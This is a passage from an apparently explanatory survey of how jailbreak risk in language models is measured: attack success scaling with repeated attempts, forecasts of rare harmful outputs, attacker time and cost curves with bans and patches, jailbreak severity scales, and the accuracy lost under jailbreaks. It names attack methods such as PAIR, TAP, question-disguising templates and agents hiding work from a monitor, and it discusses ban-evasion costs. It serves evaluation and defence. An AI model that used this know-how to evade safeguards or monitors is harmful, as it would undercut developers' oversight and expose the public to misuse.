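The fitted parameters show how this happens. For ADV-LLM, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44, which implies an average p of about 27%, with most requests either very easy or very hard. For Text Augmentation, α was 0.37 and β was 2.14, which implies an average p of only about 15%, but fewer requests were nearly impossible. ADV-LLM succeeded on the easy requests in the first few attempts and then progressed slowly. A developer who had compared the two at a single attempt would have concentrated on the method less effective for persistent attackers.

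#### Requests that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR@N always approaches 100% eventually. This may be wrong for a system with a filter that reliably blocks certain requests. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of the requests has p = 0. Then

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)),

and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. The difficulty is estimating π, since a run of failures looks much the same whether p is zero or merely tiny.

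With access to the model, an evaluator can measure a tiny p more directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample responses from an altered version of the model that complies more often, then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered version counts as a thousandth of a success. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original p. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, and could estimate a p of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The researchers also found that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, could change p by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use for predicting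 p for another.

### Whether the exponent stays fixed

SABER's long-range predictions depend on the exponent α staying the same as N grows, which Biroli disputes. In Biroli's model, p is approximately log-normal across requests, so the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. Very close to zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of p, so there are fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution implies. The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues then implies that the surviving share can't follow a true power law. The share looks like a power law over a short range of N, but its local exponent keeps rising, eventually in proportion to the logarithm of N. The rise is slower when requests differ more in difficulty.

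Biroli fitted the model to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and tested long-range prediction on two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 400 harmful requests from AdvBench. The fits used up to 100 variations of each request, and a separate run with 10,000 variations per request provided the true values. Beyond the fitted range, Biroli's predictions of the surviving share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while a SABER-style Beta fit was off by a factor of about 1.6 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B.

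On the 7B model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. No single request accounted for most of the surviving share in that range, so one unusual request did not cause the rise. Ruling this out matters because a finite test set produces a sharper change of its own. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a switch from power-law to exponential growth when even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of a harmful response. Biroli argues, however, that the switch can simply mean that only the hardest request in the test set is left.

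The fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the run it was predicting. The result is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that an evaluator could forecast it with fewer responses than direct measurement needs. Most of the experiments also used an attack that requires access to the model's internals, although results from a smaller test that changed only the text fitted the same kind of distribution.

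The main judge was also poor. In a blind check of 500 responses, a human reader confirmed only 14% of its flags on the 3B model. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 responses flagged by this judge alone were harmful, so at large N the curve reflected the judge's false alarms on those requests. Biroli repeated the analysis twice, once with a stricter judge, whose flags the reader confirmed 79% of the time, and once counting only responses that both judges flagged. The log-normal model still predicted better than the Beta fit on both Qwen models, so the main conclusion does not seem to depend on the bad judge, although the absolute success rates do.

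How much this matters to an evaluator depends on how far the prediction extrapolates. On the 3B model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. SABER's good results come from a tenfold extrapolation, and nothing in Biroli's data suggests that it is badly wrong over that distance. A hundredfold extrapolation is riskier. In the example with α = 0.4, 26% of the requests survive 100 attempts. If the exponent stays at 0.4, about 4.2% survive 10,000, but if it rises and averages 0.7 over that range, about 1.1% do. The predicted ASR differs by only three points (96% versus 99%), but the number of surviving requests differs by a factor of four. The latter is more important if the most dangerous requests are also the best guarded.

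A rising exponent would also make SABER's predictions too low, as they tended to be. Until someone tests both methods on the same frontier model, it seems sensible to calculate both estimates and report the range. All of this evidence comes from small or older models, and the spread of p could be quite different in a current frontier system with separate classifiers.

### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

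ASR@N covers repeated attempts at the same request. A developer about to release a model also worries that users will send it millions of different queries, and that one of them may work even though every query in the test set failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate p for each query in a small test set and forecast the largest p among many more queries of the same kind.

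At large N, ASR@N depends on the hardest requests, those with p near zero, whereas the forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on the few queries with the highest p. A distribution that fits well at one end may therefore be useless at the other.

The quantity Q(n) is the value of p that only one query in n exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly the highest p to expect among 1,000 queries. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. For a broad class of distributions, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries above it falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. This means that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n.

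Suppose the top 1% of test queries have a p of at least one in a million (10^(−6)), and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000 (10^(−4)). Increasing n tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, has then multiplied the exponent by two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives a highest p of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, among 10,000 queries, and applying it once more gives 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, among 100,000. The developer can therefore anticipate that a later query might work about once in 60 tries, even though no query in the test set came close to working reliably.

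The same forecast helps to answer whether anything will go wrong at all. If each of n queries gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

The probability of at least one harmful response can be large even when the probability for each query is tiny. A million independent queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, produce one harmful response on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

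Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a distribution to all the queries instead of the top ten.

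That baseline and Biroli's model are both called log-normal, but the baseline assumes that the logarithm of −log p is normally distributed, while Biroli assumes that the logarithm of p is. The baseline's poor performance here is therefore not evidence against Biroli's model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a key term, though a response can contain the term without giving instructions that would work. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed one half.

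Angell and colleagues later extended the method by applying it to their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any response a judge considers harmful. They used it to predict average and worst-case risk on queries they had not tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the method to AI agents, and trains them so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst behaviour in deployment.

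The forecasts assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test set. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries a day. They fitted the line to ten data points, so it is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test set. Their simulated attackers also did not adapt. Someone who studies the refusals and searches for weak points will probably reach a high-p query sooner than random sampling would, so the forecast is likely to be too low for such an attacker.

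## Measuring attacker effort in hours and money

Counting attempts is not a good way to measure the effort of attacking a well-guarded model, because attempts differ in how much time and money they take, and conditions change between them. Developers ban accounts that keep sending suspicious requests and fix the flaws they learn about. Skilled attackers also look for one method that works on everything, and may then share it.

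Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of compliance and the developer bans an account after 20 failures. An attacker who keeps repeating a request needs 100 attempts on average, which would take about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. But each account has only an 18% chance of success before the ban (1 − 0.99^20), so the attacker loses four or five accounts on average. If each replacement takes three hours to set up, the attack takes nearly 14 hours. A more skilled attacker might spend seven hours developing a universal jailbreak and then get every request answered on the first try. Repetition takes 100 times as many attempts per request as the universal jailbreak, but only about twice as many hours for the first request. The skilled attacker can reuse the jailbreak for later requests with almost no extra work, while the other attacker has to start again each time.

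The formulas for ASR@N assume that each request has a fixed success probability p, but a patch can cut an attack's p to almost zero overnight. A hundred attempts may therefore be more likely to succeed if they are made in one evening than if they are spread over three months.

### From requests to a cost curve

Clymer and colleagues measure effort in time instead. Their procedure, written for a hypothetical developer, produces a *safeguard evasion cost curve*, which shows how many harmful requests a person gets fulfilled for a given amount of time spent evading safeguards.

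The developer starts with a representative set of requests and recruits a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards. Some are contractors with a record of jailbreaking models, who earn a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate. Others are members of the public, who earn money only for requests they get the model to fulfill. The contractors should not own shares in the developer, which would give them a reason to fail. All of them can use whatever a novice attacker could, including published jailbreaks, black markets and a cash budget.

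Testers can take the requests in any order and word them however they like. They submit the useful parts of the model's output for grading on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). They see each score and can try again, perhaps once every five minutes. This is easier than a real attack because an attacker needs specific information at a specific stage and gets no score for a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues accept the difference because it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

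The grading also means the curve already includes any quality lost to the jailbreak. An evaluator should combine the curve with the unguarded model's success rate, because using a success rate from jailbroken responses would count that loss twice.

Each tester gets a separate curve. Suppose three testers work on 20 requests for 12 hours. Tester A finds a universal jailbreak in the tenth hour and has fulfilled all 20 requests by the end. Tester B defeats the requests one at a time and fulfills six, while tester C fulfills none. The average is about nine, which doesn't match any tester's result. Separate curves show the more important fact that one of the three testers fulfilled every request.

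The gap between A and B would be wider on a task with many steps. In its July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that needing a new jailbreak for each would raise the attacker's cost exponentially. That depends on whether the attacker can retry a blocked step. With a 50% chance of success at each of 20 steps, an attacker who can retry needs about 40 tries. If any block ends the run, the attacker needs about a million runs.

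#### Adding the cost of bans and patches

Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be noisier. So in the main evaluation, evaluators don't ban testers, but tell them when they would have lost an account and add a time penalty. A separate red team determines the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a new account takes five hours and tester B would have lost two by the sixth request, B's time for six requests rises from 12 hours to 22.

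Patching needs a different correction. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to stop newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day because acting on them takes the rest of the day, while a tester with the same jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next update. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the update after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers find too few jailbreaks to measure how well patching works, the developer can make variants of each one and give them to different testers.

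Finally, the developer combines the adjusted curves into a distribution of requests fulfilled for each amount of time, and extends the trend beyond the hours tested. This extrapolation is probably the weakest step. Tester A's curve was still flat at zero after nine hours, and no trend line fitted to it would have predicted 20 fulfilled requests by the twelfth hour. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and recommend continuing the evaluation throughout deployment, so that less depends on extrapolation. The resulting curves are an input to their equations for expected harm.

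### How long experts have needed

Published measurements are simpler than a full set of curves. AISI records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. It published figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and AISI's Xander Davies gave more in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published the same month. The 2026 figures are OpenAI's accounts of AISI's tests, from the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

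| Reported | Model | Type of request | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
| December 2025 | Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| December 2025 | One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| December 2025 | The same unnamed model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
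| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI |

The time needed to jailbreak a model differs between providers. Davies reports about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about five hours for others. It varies as much between types of request as between models. Some developers have built classifiers specifically for biological misuse, which do little to stop other requests, so an evaluator can't assume that a model that took five hours to jailbreak would take that long for every type of request. Models with published weights are much easier to attack, since users can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer can't patch copies that other people run.

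Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the figures in the table aren't fully comparable. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and could see the classifiers' decisions while testing. An outsider with the same skill would probably have needed longer. AISI also expects a novice to need far more time than its experts. The testers improve as the defences do, so the time could stay at six hours even if the safeguards have improved.

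The figures also apply to safeguards that developers later changed. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

A novice's lack of skill may not offer much protection, because a novice can pay for expert work. At an assumed $150 an hour, seven hours of that work costs about $1,000, well within the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice. If someone is willing to sell a jailbreak, the novice's cost is its price. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe responds by buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay.

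Automated searches cost far more. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, or about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 per hour. This paid for a broad defensive search, so it is not an estimate of what one jailbreak would cost an attacker.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Two jailbreaks that each took seven hours to find can differ greatly in the danger they pose. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores four factors, which correspond only loosely to the quantities in a misuse estimate:

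| Factor | What it scores | Closest quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Conditional success and uplift |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Compliance across requests |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work and AI skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Effort for each use |
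| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Effort of finding it |

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0.

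None of the four factors is a compliance rate. Breadth comes closest, but a jailbreak that works on many tasks could still succeed on one attempt in two or one in 200. Capability gain partly reflects conditional success, since Anthropic lowers the score if an expert has to pick out the few outputs that work, but it also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been severe if no other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model's p and q would be the same in both cases, so a CJS level can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first but can't replace either probability.

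### After someone publishes a jailbreak

Discoverability can go from zero to the maximum in a day. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero, and one that is already public gets full marks. Publication has an equally abrupt effect on the cost curve. For r requests,

first finder's time = search time + r × time per request,

later user's time = time to obtain the technique + r × time per request.

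Suppose finding a jailbreak technique takes seven hours and each request then takes two minutes. The person who finds it needs 7 hours 40 minutes for 20 requests, or 23 minutes per request. Someone who finds the published technique in ten minutes needs 50 minutes for the same 20 requests, or 2.5 minutes per request.

AISI's 40-fold increase compares the time needed to reuse a known attack with the time needed to develop a new one. The expert spent ten minutes finding and applying a public attack on the earlier model, and over seven hours developing a new attack on the later one. The later model is still better defended if, as seems likely, the public attacks no longer worked on it. But if someone published the new attack, the time needed could fall to minutes until the developer blocked the attack.

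A patch can work very well against a known technique. Under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, GPT-5.6 solved 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with its initial safeguards and none after further mitigations. Amazon reported a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If close to 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly, and much of the remaining protection would have to come from bans.

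Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak becoming available to everyone. In their example, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. The parameters are illustrative. The delay exists because the simulated attackers need weeks or months to carry out their plans. Clymer and colleagues say that the approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that unfold quickly.

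### What a failed search can establish

When a red team finds a jailbreak, the hours it spent are an upper limit on the effort needed by people with the same skill and access. A search that finds nothing is much less informative. Suppose testers search for 400 hours without success. If discoveries come at a constant average rate, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 3/400 per hour, or one discovery every 133 hours. If 1,000 people each spent ten hours looking after release, they would make about 75 discoveries at that rate, or seven or eight if they were only a tenth as productive as the testers. A single published discovery would reduce the effort everyone else needs.

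OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that both unlocked blocked behaviour and preserved the model's ability. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations for them. Much of its internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't see. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

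## Measuring success once the model complies

Once an attacker gets past the safeguards, the outcome depends on q, the chance that a compliant response does the task correctly. An evaluator can estimate q by running a helpful-only model on every task, or by attacking the safeguarded model and scoring its answers. The two methods can give very different figures for the same model.

### Testing with the safeguards off or under attack

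A helpful-only model gives evaluators a large sample and lets them measure success on every task, even those on which no known jailbreak works. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert red teaming and for some of its automated biology tests, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

This method leaves out whatever accuracy the attacker loses by having to use a jailbreak. It can also understate q, since Anthropic's helpful-only version was an earlier snapshot than the released model and may have been more prone to certain faults, such as overstating what a design could achieve. Poor prompting can lower the estimate more. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried ten ways of prompting Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,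 the model got 59.1% right when asked for the answer alone and 92.4% with the best of the ten prompts, with no jailbreak in either case. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have put q at less than two thirds of its value.

Scoring answers under attack captures any accuracy lost to the jailbreak, but only for the attacks the evaluator tried and the tasks on which they worked. If the model complies mostly on easier tasks, q remains unknown for the tasks it still refuses. The evaluator also needs someone who can tell whether a dangerous answer is correct. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that they knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and warned that publishing one could be a security risk.

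They instead measured compliance on 1,111 dangerous questions and accuracy on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge, then multiplied the two. To keep refusals from affecting accuracy, they counted the option letter with the highest model probability as the answer, even if the model would have refused. The product is only a rough proxy, partly because the two measurements come from different questions.

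### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues brought the two methods together by asking the same questions with and without a jailbreak. For a given attack and set of questions, they define

JailSucc = P(the model does not refuse),

JailUtil = P(the answer is correct | the model does not refuse),

BaseUtil = P(the original model's answer is correct),

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

The original model is the one before anyone made it refuse, so BaseUtil corresponds to helpful-only success. The last line is the jailbreak tax, and rearranging it gives q from a helpful-only measurement:

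q = JailUtil = BaseUtil × (1 − JTax).

For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. An attack called PAIR reduced that accuracy by 91% (the tax), so only about 0.939 × 0.09, or 8.5%, of the jailbroken answers were correct.

The formula can mislead when the model still refuses many questions, because BaseUtil covers all of them and JailUtil covers only those it answered. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the original model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. BaseUtil is then 60%. If the jailbroken model answers only the easy questions and its accuracy on them falls by a third, JailUtil is also 60% and the tax comes out as zero. Calculating BaseUtil on just the questions that the jailbroken model answered gives the correct tax of one third.

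#### Making harmless questions forbidden

Marking an answer about weapons takes expertise, and even experts may disagree, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions instead. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, along with 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and some harder competition problems.

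The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They gave some models an instruction, which the attacker could not change, to refuse the subject. They gave others extra training to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded the maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the calculations. Because strange wording might cause mistakes, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could still solve when reworded this way.

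The models mostly refused. Without an attack, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school maths problems under the instruction and 95.5% after the extra training. Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

#### What the attacks cost

The eight attacks reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. The largest loss was 92% of its accuracy, on maths. Other attacks caused almost no loss, including one that uses a large number of examples and another that retrains the model. These small losses show that the large ones weren't caused by refusal training damaging the model, because then no attack could have recovered its full accuracy.

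Accuracy fell less for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but still by up to 26% under PAIR and a related attack called TAP. Both attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, so an evaluator who looked only at compliance would have judged them almost perfect.

Nikolić and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For most attacks, the larger models lost about the same share of their accuracy as the smaller ones. Harder questions did not consistently increase the loss either. Under the PAIR attack, the 70B model lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but even more on school maths.

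### Smaller losses in newer models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers recorded the best score from the ten prompts, assuming that a determined attacker would look for a good prompt.

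Averaged over all the jailbreaks and benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. The benchmarks contributed very unevenly to the second figure:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
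| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (genetic engineering) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's 7.7% average loss. Without it, the average would be 3.5%. The benchmark also seems to have only 33 questions, since all the normal accuracies on it are multiples of 1/33. With so few questions, taking the best of ten prompts favours lucky scores, with or without a jailbreak, so the 25% loss on this benchmark is probably the least reliable figure for Opus 4.6.

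Jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more on tasks that require reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark depends on reasoning by comparing accuracy under the best reasoning prompt with accuracy when the model was asked for the answer alone. The difference was about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

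The stronger models do better partly because they can decipher what the attacker sends. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text of the question, and Opus 4.5 could decipher several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more.

An average over 28 jailbreaks doesn't describe any particular attacker. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and a few substantially reduced every model's performance. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Zhu and colleagues consider the strongest against deployed classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. For an attacker who has that jailbreak, 2% is a better estimate of the loss than the 7.7% average. Whether a model generally loses more capability under jailbreaks that are better at evading classifiers is a separate question.

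#### A larger loss in agents

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on agents. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% on average without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced the score by an average of 40.0%, to about 35%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model had lost only 8 to 15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks.

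The 40% figure could be wrong in either direction. The agents were supposed to disguise all their work to avoid detection by a monitor, but under the disguising jailbreaks they left roughly a quarter to three quarters of it in plain text. Disguising all of it might have reduced their performance more. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might find versions that reduce performance less. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did much worse here than on the benchmarks, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to their adaptation of it.

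Jailbreaking does not always make agents much less capable. In AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared jailbroken runs with runs on harmless versions of the same tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2% when jailbroken and 89.9% on the harmless versions, a loss of about 6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 82% on both. These results come from one simple attack that did not have to evade a monitor.

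### Why the two studies differ

The attacks are probably the main reason. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses with attacks that reword the request, which can change or obscure the question even when the attacker tries to leave it intact. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, and none of the 28 jailbreaks rewords each question separately. A template may make the question hard to read, but a model that can read it has all the information it needs.

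The later study also tested more capable models, roughly at or above the top of the earlier study's range on WMDP biology questions. The largest Llama normally answered 82.8% of these correctly, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, answered 82.2%. Both findings about model size could be right if the tax stays high up to roughly that level of ability and falls beyond it. Running the rewording attacks on a model like Opus 4.6 would test this.

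Zhu and colleagues also tried harder to get good answers, by taking the best of ten prompts. Using one fixed prompt would have lowered scores by several percentage points for most jailbreaks.

Their questions were harmless, however, and nobody had trained the models to avoid them, so the jailbreaks had no refusal to overcome. The study therefore measures how much performance drops when a model has to read and answer a jailbroken question, but would miss any drop caused by a remaining tendency to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues could detect that kind of drop, since their jailbreaks had to overcome a refusal.

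The two studies also count refusals differently. Zhu and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If a jailbroken model refused a tenth of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as before, they would record a loss of 10%, while Nikolić and colleagues would record none. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes the measured loss larger, so it can't explain why the later study found smaller losses. But an evaluator who multiplied Zhu and colleagues' result by p would count any refusals twice.

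### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Guessing scores 25% on average when there are four options, which can hide part of the loss. Haiku 4.5's WMDP score fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%, or 47% if only accuracy above guessing is counted. For Opus 4.6, the same correction changes the loss only from 2% to 3%.

The answer options also help a model that can recognise the right answer but not produce it, and a real attacker would have no such list to give the model. In half of the prompts that Zhu and colleagues used, the options appeared in plain text after the jailbroken question.

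A high score on test questions doesn't show that the model can help someone finish a task. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the full version of the virology test, on which human experts average 0.221. But when Anthropic asked biology experts to develop weapons scenarios with a helpful-only version, they gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, where 2 means that it "saves expert meaningful time". The reviewers documented scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses.

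People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. So if success means completing the task, q depends on the user as well as the model. An evaluator who measures q with experts should expect a lower value for novices.

### Answers that only sound dangerous

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confusion is the Final Barrier* that jailbroken answers often sound harmful without containing real knowledge, and that automated judges can't tell the difference. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) had already concluded that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, with content the model made up. If so, a judge could report a high attack success rate when q is close to zero.

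Yan and colleagues tested what models know about drugs, weapons and fraud by writing questions based on technical manuals and underground forums. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen2.5, without a jailbreak. The models' answers to open-ended questions contained only 17 to 28% of the expected key terms. The researchers also asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time. The models answered 48 to 58% of these questions correctly every time and 82 to 84% correctly at least once.

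Yan and colleagues read the higher figures as a sign of considerable latent knowledge, but guessing could explain most of the difference. A model that knew 55% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would answer about 56% of the questions correctly every time and about 81% correctly at least once.

Their evidence about judges is stronger. They replaced all the factual content in a set of dangerous answers with false information but kept the malicious tone, then tested five judging methods, each with the same four models as the judge. On average, the judges still flagged 76% of the answers as successful jailbreaks, though the rate ranged from 0% for one combination of method and model to 100% for several. Requiring two judges to agree may help. In Biroli's human audit, the reader confirmed 88% of the responses that both judges had flagged, a higher share than for either judge alone.

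The claim that models lack dangerous knowledge has held up less well. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Mythos 5.1's virology score shows how much some kinds of specialist knowledge have improved since then. Even the older models were good at planning. They scored about 0.85 out of 1 for completing harmless tasks with the same structure as harmful ones, though the judge was another language model. That planning ability might have been useful to someone who already had the missing facts.

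#### Evidence that would settle it for one task

Success on a particular task depends on whether the model's answers work. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can often find out by running the code against a copy of the target. In other fields, the evaluator needs a marking scheme written for the task. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that a lack of case-specific criteria had led to misleading conclusions about how effective the attacks were.

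*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes judging each answer's correctness and harmfulness by comparing it with a reference answer. But the references draw on language models' knowledge, so they could contain the same mistakes as the answers. Detailed scoring criteria can also fail. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design partly because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. The scoring can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

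A stronger test would have experts grade answers from the helpful-only model and the jailbroken model on the same tasks, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Adding some falsified answers, like those of Yan and colleagues, would show whether the experts can detect errors.

Suppose the jailbroken model complies on all 40 tasks and gets 12 right, so q is 0.30. If the helpful-only model gets 30 right, the jailbreak tax is 60%, and a better jailbreak could raise q to as much as 0.75 with no change to the model. If the helpful-only model also gets 12 right, the model probably lacks the necessary knowledge, as Yan and colleagues would predict, and a better jailbreak would not help. The attacker's current chance of success is the same in both cases, but only the first estimate could become outdated when someone finds a better attack.

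### Choosing a value for q

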